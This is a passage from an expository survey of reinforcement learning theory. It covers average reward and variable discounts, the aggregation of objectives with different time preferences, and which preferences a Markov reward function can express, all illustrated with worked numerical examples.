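Average reward also violates horizon continuity. Running the worn machine for n days and then repairing it has an average of 2, however large n is, but never repairing it has an average of 1. Pitis's axioms therefore exclude average reward as a utility, even though it fits the general equation with R = 0 and Γ = 1. Whether this counts against average reward or against the axiom depends on the task. The first few days may not matter for a data centre that will run for decades, but for a person on a cliff, postponing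 the descent indefinitely is worse than descending immediately.

Research on average reward is active. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the argument that average reward is a more principled choice for continuing tasks. Two other papers extend it to actions that take varying amounts of time, where the natural measure is reward per unit of time. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) analyses when a learning algorithm for such problems converges. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends average reward particularly for tasks in which the best policy keeps returning to the same states.

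*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that much of this work assumes the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Irreversible steps, like those on the cliff, can violate this assumption. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, reports significant recent progress on efficient algorithms with performance guarantees, but says many fundamental statistical questions remain open.

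### Inferring a variable discount from people

Pitis suggests that inverse reinforcement learning should infer both R and Γ instead of assuming a fixed discount. But optimal behaviour alone can't distinguish them. A walker who always descends at once fits the variable discounts in the cliff example, but also fits an optimizing MDP with any fixed γ. The learner needs information about worse policies, which it could get from comparisons, or from mistakes if it has a reliable model of them.

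Such a comparison could use the gambles on the cliff. If a person is indifferent between waiting one step and a gamble in which they descend now with probability p and otherwise never descend, then Γ for waiting is p. But the person has to imagine staying on a path forever, which is harder than comparing two short clips.

Discount factors are also hard to judge directly. They depend on the length of a step, so a discount of 0.5 per year becomes about 0.94 per month. Small errors can also have a large effect, since increasing a fixed discount from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant reward by about 11 per cent.

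Pitis therefore proposes asking instead about accumulated weights, or how much a state counts in total over all future visits. For a walker who stays on one path forever, this weight is 1 / (1 − Γ), which is 2 on the high path and 8 on the middle path. Pitis argues that these totals are easier to interpret and don't depend on how one divides time into steps.

Pitis also suggests a way to avoid a single model of all preferences. The person chooses between goals, and the agent then uses a separate MDP to pursue the chosen one. On the cliff, the person could choose the low path, and an ordinary reward with a fixed discount would be enough to get the walker there. If the low path is closed, the person can choose again instead of relying on how that reward happens to rank the other two.

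## Combining objectives that discount the future differently

Many agents have to serve several goals at once. A household robot may work for two people, and a single person may want both leisure and achievement. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses an example called the Procrastinator's Peril to show how adding up the values of objectives can fail when each has its own reward and fixed discount.

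Each day, a person either plays for a reward of 0.5 or works for a reward of 0.3. The person cares about play mostly when it happens today, so play has a discount factor of 0.5. Work tomorrow matters almost as much as work today, so work has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
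| play once, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers and again prefers to play one more day. An agent that re-plans every day therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The sum of the objectives is inconsistent over time, even though each objective is consistent on its own. Playing on a given day instead of working gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so on that day it looks better by 0.2. One day earlier, discounting reduces the gain to 0.25 and the loss to 0.27, so playing looks worse by 0.02. Foreseeing this reversal doesn't help if today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's, because playing today is still worth 0.2 more than working.

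Economists noticed the difficulty in the 1960s, when Marglin and Feldstein looked for a single discount rate for a society whose members differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with a discount factor of 0.8. If each receives 10 units of utility today, their combined value is 20. If each receives 15 units tomorrow, it is 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so together they choose the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they choose to wait for the 15.

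If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t), which is the gym-goer's hyperbolic weighting. Pooled data from people who are each consistent over time can therefore look like the behaviour of one person who isn't.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up values is not an arbitrary choice. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group has to do so under three conditions. Each member's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, the group's preferences satisfy them too, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then

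V_group = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where c is a constant and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the same for every state and policy. Any non-linear way of trading the members' values off breaks one of the conditions.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each member's utility has an arbitrary scale, so doubling V₁ and halving w₁ changes nothing. Pitis uses the indifference condition, rather than a stronger one about preference, to allow negative weights, so that a group can count a sociopath's wishes against an option.

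### Why no combined discount works

If the group must also be dynamically consistent, then, as the cliff example showed, it needs its own discount, γ_G, which may vary with the state and action but not with the plan that follows.

Take two plans that start tomorrow, after the same action today. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans in the two members' values tomorrow. We can calculate the difference in group value today in two ways:

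- Discount each member's difference, then add: w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂
- Add the members' differences, then discount: γ_G(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. If the plans differ only for the first member, D₂ is zero and γ_G must equal γ₁. If they differ only for the second, γ_G must equal γ₂.

The work and play example contains such pairs. In the first pair, one option is to play once and then work for ever, and the other is a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of working for ever and a 10 per cent chance of playing for ever. Both have a work value of 2.7, but their play values are 0.5 and 0.1. The difference of 0.4 tomorrow counts for 0.2 today, so γ_G must be 0.5. The second pair consists of the same plan and a fair coin flip between playing for ever and working for ever. Both have a play value of 0.5, but their work values are 2.7 and 1.5. The difference of 1.2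 tomorrow counts for 1.08 today, so γ_G must be 0.9.

Pitis proves that no method of combining preferences satisfies all these conditions if members can have any discounts and every member has some influence. Letting the discount vary doesn't help, because the group still needs a single discount for an action to which its members assign two different ones.

Economists had proved related results for streams of consumption. A group's preferences are stationary if postponing two options equally never changes their order. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a group that respects its members' preferences can be stationary only if all members share one constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv prove that a group utility function that respects unanimous preferences is either inconsistent over time or copies a single member's preferences. The published version of their work, *Collective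 dynamic choice* (2015), shows that voting doesn't solve the problem, because non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive decisions.

### Remembering the weights

The proof assumes that the group uses the same weights today and tomorrow. If the weights can depend on history, the two calculations agree when each member's weight shrinks by that member's own discount:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ

The group's own discount can then be 1, because the weights already include the discounting. In the example, both objectives start with a weight of 1.

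| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

The agent plays on the first day and works from then on, for a total of 3.20. It never wants to revise this plan.

These rewards aren't Markov in the original model, which has only one state. A Markov reward on that state could make "play once, then work" optimal only by making every plan optimal. But the rewards become Markov if the designer adds the current weights to the state. This adds one number per objective, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

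With fixed discounts, the time step alone determines the weights. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz turn such problems into ordinary ones by adding the time step to the state. They give practical reasons for using several discounts, such as production costs and computer prices that fall at different rates. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that if the states and actions are finite, some optimal policy eventually follows a fixed rule, as the agent does here from the second day. If discounts vary with the action, the agent has to track the weights because the time step no longer determines them.

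The rule doesn't determine the group's discount. Setting it to 0.9 would keep the weight on work at 1 and multiply the weight on play by 5/9 each day, without changing any decision along the way. The choice of discount would matter when comparing prospects with different histories. Pitis calls the choice a normative question and doesn't answer it.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, had already derived the same rule for weights in reply to Jackson and Yariv. They separate consistency from time invariance, which means ranking future options by the same rule at every date. A person with a fixed discount rate has both properties, but a group whose members discount differently can have only one of them. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency included time invariance, so their theorem doesn't rule out a consistent group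 whose weights change over time.

The same distinction affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment, in which people chose payments for others who discounted the future differently. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that each planner made only one-off choices. Testing consistency would require asking each planner to choose again after the first payment was delivered. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending that rejected constant weights but found considerable support for weights that change over time.

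### Fairness between people and generations

With remembered weights, the most patient objective gradually comes to dominate. After ten days, the weight on play is about 0.3 per cent of the weight on work. Smaller differences in patience have the same effect more slowly. If two people have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the less patient person's relative weight falls to about 36 per cent after 100 steps and to less than 1 per cent after 500. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes the extreme case in economic growth models, where everyone except the most patient person eventually consumes almost nothing.

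Whether this is unfair depends on what people received earlier. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner divides it equally, and ten years later Ada has spent much more of her share. A planner who remembers the original division leaves Bertha's savings alone, but one who starts over with the same weights gives some of them to Ada. Most people would probably think Bertha should keep her savings.

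The case for remembering the past is weaker if the people making the decisions change. When a country finds oil, each generation will decide anew how much to extract, and Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such decisions better. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) similarly notes that a society may not want its current decisions to depend on how it allocated a resource ten years ago.

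The procrastination example also involves a conflict between generations if we treat each day's decision-maker as a different person. Under the best plan, the first one gets 3.20 and all later ones get 3.00. The later ones would also like to play for a day, but the first one's preferences permanently determine the plan. Working every day treats everyone equally, but letting the first one play would benefit that person and hurt nobody. Pitis cites proofs that it is impossible in general to treat all generations equally and also accept every such improvement.

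As a compromise, the agent could reset the weights every N steps, which in the example means playing once every N days. Pitis prefers "historical discounting", which at each step mixes the remembered weights with the weights that current preferences would give. A parameter η sets the share of the remembered weights. In a test, the person's preference shifted over ten days from playing daily to playing once every ten days.

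| η | Resulting behaviour | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing and later preferences eventually take over. But the later decision-makers wait 50 days for this, and the agent is no longer fully consistent.

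*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) restores a single fixed discount by requiring the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if every person in every generation shares it. The planner may therefore overrule everyone alive today. If the horizon is long and people's tastes differ enough, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person. For instance, Patience gives tomorrow's consumption a weight of 0.8, but people living tomorrow give it full weight, so counting them too pushes the combined weight above 0.8.

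### Testing the assumptions

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop this assumption. In their example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their expected utilities after seeing the cake cannot carry out this bet. Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift towards the person whose beliefs better predict what the robot observes.

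But both people like the bet only because they disagree about the facts. Under any single probability for red, the total expected value is 30 for the bet and 40 for sharing. Pitis therefore suggests trying to bring the probabilities together, or using the agent's own, when the agent is better informed.

The indifference condition rules out some concern for equality. Suppose one coin flip gives a prize to either Ann or Bob, and another gives prizes to both or neither. Each person has an even chance of a prize in both flips. If Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the flips, the condition requires the group to be indifferent too, but someone who dislikes unequal outcomes would choose the second. About two thirds of the planners in Jackson and Yariv's experiment seemed to count inequality against an option. A defender of the condition can answer that if Ann and Bob dislike inequality themselves,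 they aren't indifferent between the flips.

Giving everyone the same time preference would remove the impossibility, an option Pitis raises without endorsing. It would override much real variation. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5 per cent of the variation in patience was within countries. People also have good reasons for some of these differences. Jackson and Yariv cite Canadian data suggesting that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 per cent longer than his, so she has reason to value savings differently. There is also no agreed discount rate to impose. Feng and Ke recall that the Stern review used a rate near zero to argue for immediate action on climate change, and that the economist William Nordhaus replied that the conclusion does not hold at market rates.

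### Rewards learned from several people

A learner that pools people's answers combines their preferences even if its designer never chose how. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods assume one reward function produced all the answers and treat disagreement as noise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that if a single policy must serve everyone, the best target is the average reward across user types. Finding this average requires additional information about the people who answered.

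Pooled comparisons alone can favour an option with a lower average reward. Suppose six people in ten prefer A to B by 2 units of reward, and the other four prefer B by 4. On average, the ten prefer B by 0.4. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the second chooses B 98 per cent of the time, so A wins about 54 per cent of all comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes this as a Borda-style result, named after a voting method that scores options by how many others they beat. The paper shows that recording how long people take to answer can recover the average preference, even if the answers are anonymous.

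An average reward is still not enough if people discount differently. Research on combining objectives often assumes that everyone uses the same discount. For example, *Policy Aggregation* (2024) gives each person a separate reward function but uses one discount for all. The assumption is harmless when a language model's whole answer counts as a single action, but it matters for a household robot or an agent that works over many turns.

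To serve two people with such an agent, a learner would need each person's reward and discount, so it would have to record who gave which answer. The discounts are hard to learn from short clips. The weights are even harder to learn, because choices don't show how one person's units of utility compare with another's. The designer has to set the starting weights and decide whether a person who got their way last year should count for less today.

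## Which preferences a Markov reward can represent

In the work-and-play example, the best plan was to play once and then work, but no Markov reward on the original state could make this plan better than all the others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues ask more generally which tasks a Markov reward can express and how a designer can find such a reward.

### Three kinds of task

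Abel and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and actions, a start state and a fixed discount factor γ. They consider only deterministic policies without memory. The designer, Alice, can state her task in one of three forms, and each form has its own test of whether a reward function expresses the task.

- *A set of acceptable policies.* All acceptable policies must have the same value from the start state, and every other policy must have a lower value.
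- *A policy ordering.* The values from the start state must agree with every comparison Alice has made, though she may leave some pairs unranked.
- *A trajectory ordering.* The same applies to the returns of trajectories of some fixed length.

A set of acceptable policies is a policy ordering with only two ranks. Abel and colleagues also define a looser version for sets, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

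### Two rooms and two colours

Their main counterexample is a task in which the agent has to act differently in two states. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, and on each visit it sets the light to red or blue. Alice wants the rooms to have different colours so that visitors can tell them apart, but she doesn't care which room is red, so two of the four policies are acceptable.

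Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the two rooms. If the robot starts in room 1 and chooses colour x there and colour y in room 2, the same two rewards recur every two steps, so

V(x, y) = [r₁(x) + γr₂(y)] / (1 − γ²)

Each of the four possible rewards appears once on both sides of the following equation, which therefore holds for every reward function:

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

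If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value v, then the two unacceptable policies must also have an average value of v. Neither value can exceed v, so both equal v. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

The looser version doesn't help with this task, because the two sums would differ if both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones. It does help with a task such as "at least one room should be red". With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for red in either room, the values are as follows.

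| Room 1 | Room 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | 10 |
| red | blue | 5.3 |
| blue | red | 4.7 |
| blue | blue | 0 |

The three acceptable policies are all better than the unacceptable one. But if Alice required the three to be equally good, the equation would make the unacceptable one equally good too.

Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount or transition probabilities would not make the task with different colours expressible. In any MDP, whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on which of several optimal actions the agent takes elsewhere, so if red and blue are both optimal in both rooms, every combination is optimal, including the same colour in both. The example also shows that a Markov reward can't express one trajectory ordering, since the returns of the two-step trajectories satisfy the same equation.

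A more familiar task with this problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. If all four policies are optimal from every cell, then all four moves are optimal in every cell, so a robot that keeps changing direction is also optimal.

A Markov reward also cannot express a preference between policies that differ only in states they never reach. Suppose two policies keep a robot on the ground floor forever and differ only in which way it would turn in the cellar, and Alice accepts only the one that would turn left. Both policies lead to the same behaviour, so they have the same value under every reward function.

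### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Alice doesn't have to look for such contradictions by hand. Because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by its discounted visit counts, every comparison between policies is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program can then search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, it works like this:

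1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted counts for all acceptable policies and all fringe policies.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values, and every fringe policy to be worse by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

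In the example with the lights, the fringe consists of the two policies that use one colour throughout. Each must have a value at least ε below v, so their values sum to at most 2v − 2ε. But by the equation above, their values sum to 2v. The largest possible ε is therefore zero, and the program reports that no reward exists.

Checking only the fringe is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, a series of these changes would lead to it from an acceptable policy and pass through the fringe. That is impossible because every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable one, so all optimal policies are acceptable. A series of changes from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must then also pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe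 policy and therefore worse than every acceptable one.

This saves a great deal of work because, on the grid with 10,000 cells and four moves, a policy has only 30,000 neighbours that differ in one cell, out of 4^10,000 policies in total. For policy and trajectory orderings, the program uses one inequality for each comparison. It is efficient relative to the number of comparisons, but a complete policy ordering on this grid would be far too long to write down.

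The program also works only if rewards can be any number. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice can use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### How often random tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the program on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied six properties one at a time: the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

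The fraction of sets of acceptable policies that a Markov reward could express was below one in nearly all cases. It was clearly higher under the looser version, which doesn't require acceptable policies to be equally good. It fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the policies in them became more different. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

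The argument about the lights explains the effect of differences between policies. If two optimal policies differ in three states that both visit, then all 2³ = 8 combinations of their actions are optimal. A set of exactly two policies can therefore be expressed with equal values only if they differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in just one state.

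Random sets of policies are also unlike most tasks that people specify. Few designers want exactly two unrelated policies and none of the policies between them. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often designers run into them.

A second experiment used the grid world with a goal square and a fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. Alice's two acceptable policies were so cautious that, next to the fire, the agent never tried to move directly towards the goal and relied on slipping to make progress. An agent trained on the reward from the linear program quickly learned one of these policies. An agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward is a valid specification of a less cautious task.

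### One task in several environments

Alice may not know which environment the agent, Bob, will work in. She can combine the inequalities from several environments in one linear program, which finds a single reward that works in all of them, if one exists. But Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none, even if a suitable reward exists for each environment separately.

In their example, Bob is equally likely to start in an east or a west room and has two actions, A and B. In the first environment, A keeps him where he is and B takes him to the other room. In the second, the effects are reversed. Alice wants Bob to choose A in the east room and B in the west room.

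| Environment | Where the acceptable behaviour leads | A reward that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| A stays, B switches | Bob ends up in the east room for good | east 1, west −1 |
| A switches, B stays | Bob ends up in the west room for good | east −1, west 1 |

A single reward function can't make one room both better and worse than another. Abel and colleagues conclude that the person designing the reward must know exactly which environment the learning agent will be in.

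This conclusion is stronger than the example supports, because the proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, Alice can give a reward of 1 for choosing A in the east room or B in the west room, and −1 for the opposite choices. This works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are similar counterexamples for rewards that depend on actions, but don't prove it.

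In the example, Alice wants the same actions in both environments even though they lead to opposite results. This makes sense if she cares about the actions themselves, in which case rewarding the actions is appropriate. But if she cares about where Bob ends up, her acceptable policies should change with the environment. A list of acceptable policies doesn't show whether she cares about actions or results, which is one reason to start from preferences over what happens instead.

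### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start with preferences over lotteries on finite trajectories, assume these preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, and then add conditions one at a time to see how much simpler the utility function becomes.

Their first condition is memorylessness. If two possible futures start from the same state, the person's preference between them doesn't depend on how they got there. Alice's preferences about the lights violate this, since she prefers blue in room 2 after red in room 1, and red after blue. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memoryless preferences always have a utility of the form

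u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ)

where t is a single transition, τ is the trajectory that follows, and m(t) is a positive multiplier. Apart from minor differences, this is Pitis's equation with a variable discount, derived from preferences over trajectories instead of prospects.

When a multiplier scales the value of what follows, two options that are each preferred can be worth less together than their alternatives. Suppose someone can drink wine (worth 2) or water (worth 1) at dinner and then go to a great concert (worth 10) or a good one (worth 9). Wine makes the person sleepy, so it multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.1, while water leaves it unchanged. The person prefers wine to water on its own, and prefers the great concert whatever they drank. Yet wine and the great concert are worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 together, while water and the good concert are worth 1 + 9 = 10.

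A stronger condition, additivity, rules this out by requiring that one future be better than another by the same amount after every possible past. All multipliers are then 1, and the utility is a plain sum of rewards, so wine and the great concert would be worth 12. A fixed discount can still be represented as a constant chance that the interaction ends after each step.

If additivity holds, a learner also needs fewer preference queries, because a person's preferences over lotteries that start from one state determine their preferences over everything that can happen after that state.

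The strongest condition is that only the first and last states of a trajectory matter. The utility is then the change in a potential, φ(last state) − φ(first state). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this condition fits chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, where judges score how the athlete moves. They also warn that, in inverse reinforcement learning, an ordinary reward function may not capture a demonstrator's preferences unless those preferences are additive.

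### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues combine these cases in a single fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a transition, and let A and B be any two things that could follow it, including lotteries. The axiom requires each transition to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the person is always indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1 / (1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B without t
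- t followed by B with probability 1 / (1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A without t

For example, let t be a wait at a station, with a reward of −1. Let A be a concert worth 10 and B a film worth 4.

| γ(t) | Wait, then concert | Wait, then film | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 4 = 3 | ½ × 9 + ½ × 4 = 6.5 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 6.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 + 2 = 1 | ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4 | ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4 |

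With γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin flips. The person has to wait in half of the cases either way, and doesn't mind whether the wait delays the concert or the film. With γ(t) = 0.5, the person would no longer be indifferent with a fair coin, because delaying the concert loses more value than delaying the film, and the lotteries would be worth 4 and 5.5. The odds have to change to two to one to make the person indifferent again.

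In terms of utility, the axiom means that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting t first shrinks the difference between any two futures by the same factor. In the second row of the table, the difference between the concert and the film falls from 6 to 3.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when there are a Markov reward r(t) and a variable discount γ(t) for which

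u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every history h, and the person ranks lotteries by expected u. The reward is unique except for its scale. The proof is short:

1. The vNM axioms supply a utility function. Shift it so that the empty history, in which nothing happens, has a utility of 0.
2. Let r(t) be the utility of t followed by nothing.
3. In the fifth axiom, let A be the history h and B the empty history. The equation above becomes u(t, then h) − r(t) = γ(t) u(h), which is the formula in the theorem.
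4. Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t, then A) − γ(t) u(A) equals r(t) whatever A is. Setting the expressions for A and B equal gives the fifth axiom.

The revised paper refers to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

The same theorem covers several common objectives. If every discount is 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to additivity. If discounts may be any positive number, it is equivalent to memorylessness. As in White's account, a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. The preferences therefore determine the discount, so the designer can't choose it separately.

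Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes r and γ from comparisons involving each transition on its own and the same transition twice in a row. If waiting once is worth −1 and waiting twice is worth −1.5, then −1.5 = −1 + γ × (−1), so γ is 0.5. The calculation divides by the reward, so it can't find the discount of a transition with a reward of 0, such as an ordinary step on the way to a goal. To find that discount, the designer would have to place the transition before two other outcomes and compare the results, as in the lotteries above.

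Other work changes individual axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the fifth axiom to a fixed discount. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom and obtains a ranked list of rewards, where a lower one matters only if the higher ones are tied. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps Pitis's reward and variable discount but applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment. An agent may then value randomising its own actions, which the usual independence axiom rules out.

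### What happens without the fifth axiom

Without the fifth axiom, the reward at each step can still be the change in utility, but it may depend on the whole history. For the robot with the lights, suppose a finished pair of rooms has utility 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match, and the first room alone has utility 0.

| Room 1 | Action in room 2 | Utility before | Utility after | Reward |
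|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| blue | blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the same action in the same room in both rows but earns different rewards. Here the designer only has to add the colour of room 1 to the state, but in general computing such a reward may take more memory than the agent or the designer has.

Alice's preferences violate the fifth axiom. She prefers blue to red in room 2 when "red in room 1" comes first, but red to blue when "blue in room 1" comes first. Under the axiom, each first step multiplies the original difference between blue and red by a nonnegative number, so the two resulting differences can't have opposite signs.

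The counterexample with the cellar fails for another reason. Bowling and colleagues assume that a person judges policies only by the lotteries over histories they produce. Under this assumption, the person can't prefer one of two policies that differ only in what the robot would do in a cellar it never enters, because both produce the same lottery. If the robot might enter the cellar, the lotteries differ and the person can prefer one.

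Alice could reasonably care how a robot would behave in an emergency that never happens. She would probably care because she isn't certain that it will never happen, or because she may use the robot elsewhere. Both reasons concern histories that are possible in some environment, and Bowling and colleagues define preferences over histories without reference to any particular environment. This definition also removes the problem of the east and west rooms. If a reward and discount represent Alice's preferences over all lotteries on histories, they rank policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions.

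### Is the reward hypothesis settled?

Bowling and colleagues consider the reward hypothesis settled, though neither affirmed nor refuted, in the sense that anyone who uses a Markov reward can now see which conditions the goal has to satisfy. People disagree about whether goals should satisfy these conditions.

Psychologists have documented many ways human choices violate the vNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals may be consistent even when their behavior in pursuing them is not. This defends the reward hypothesis as a claim about rational goals, but it is less useful for methods that infer rewards from people. If someone's answers violate an axiom, the learner has to distinguish a mistake from a goal that no Markov reward can represent, and the answers alone may not be enough to do so.

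Abel and Ho take the meaning of a reward function to be a preference ordering, and they treat the question of which preferences a Markov reward can represent as one about notation. Different reward functions can have the same meaning, just as different sentences can. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are best.

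Notations also differ in how easily one can combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that at one time wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and at another wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for the two goals may send the rat straight to the large cheese and past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning lets the rat collect all three.

On this view, an inexpressible task is one that a particular notation can't express, and a designer can look for another notation, such as temporal logic formulas or small programs that produce rewards. Markov rewards remain attractive because efficient planning methods exist for them. Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem by describing it as holding for every finite environment. The original theorem establishes only that inexpressible tasks exist in some environments. With one state and two actions, for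 example, a Markov reward can express every set of acceptable policies.

The disagreement about completeness is more basic, because it concerns whether a goal orders all options at all. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues stress that a goal must obey all five axioms to be expressed as a Markov reward. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses values that may be incomparable. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. The economist Robert Aumann had already criticised completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of the person who holds the preferences.

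A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. If a person is indifferent between two careers, a small pay rise in one should settle the choice, but someone who finds the careers incomparable may remain undecided. A scalar reward can't represent the second person's preferences, because increasing one of two equal numbers always makes it larger than the other.

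How serious this is depends on what it means to express a goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* lets Alice leave pairs unranked and requires a reward function to agree only with the comparisons she makes. The reward function will still rank the other pairs, and Bob will act on that ranking. Bowling and colleagues require the reward's ranking to match the person's preferences exactly, so under their definition no reward function can express an incomplete preference. The more permissive definition is harmless if Alice doesn't mind how Bob chooses between the unranked options, but not if she wanted him to leave those choices to her.

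*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025, revised 2026) challenges two of the axioms on biological grounds. Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argue that living things have goals that don't fit it. Evolution has produced grass and grasshoppers, which survive in different ways, and there is no fact about which is better. Hamidi and Deacon take this as a failure of completeness.

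This argument seems to misapply the completeness axiom, which concerns a single person's or agent's preferences over its own possible futures. A grasshopper or a designer may still be able to rank the outcomes it faces, even though nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. Evolution would violate the axiom only if it had preferences of its own, and Hamidi and Deacon describe it as a process without an objective.

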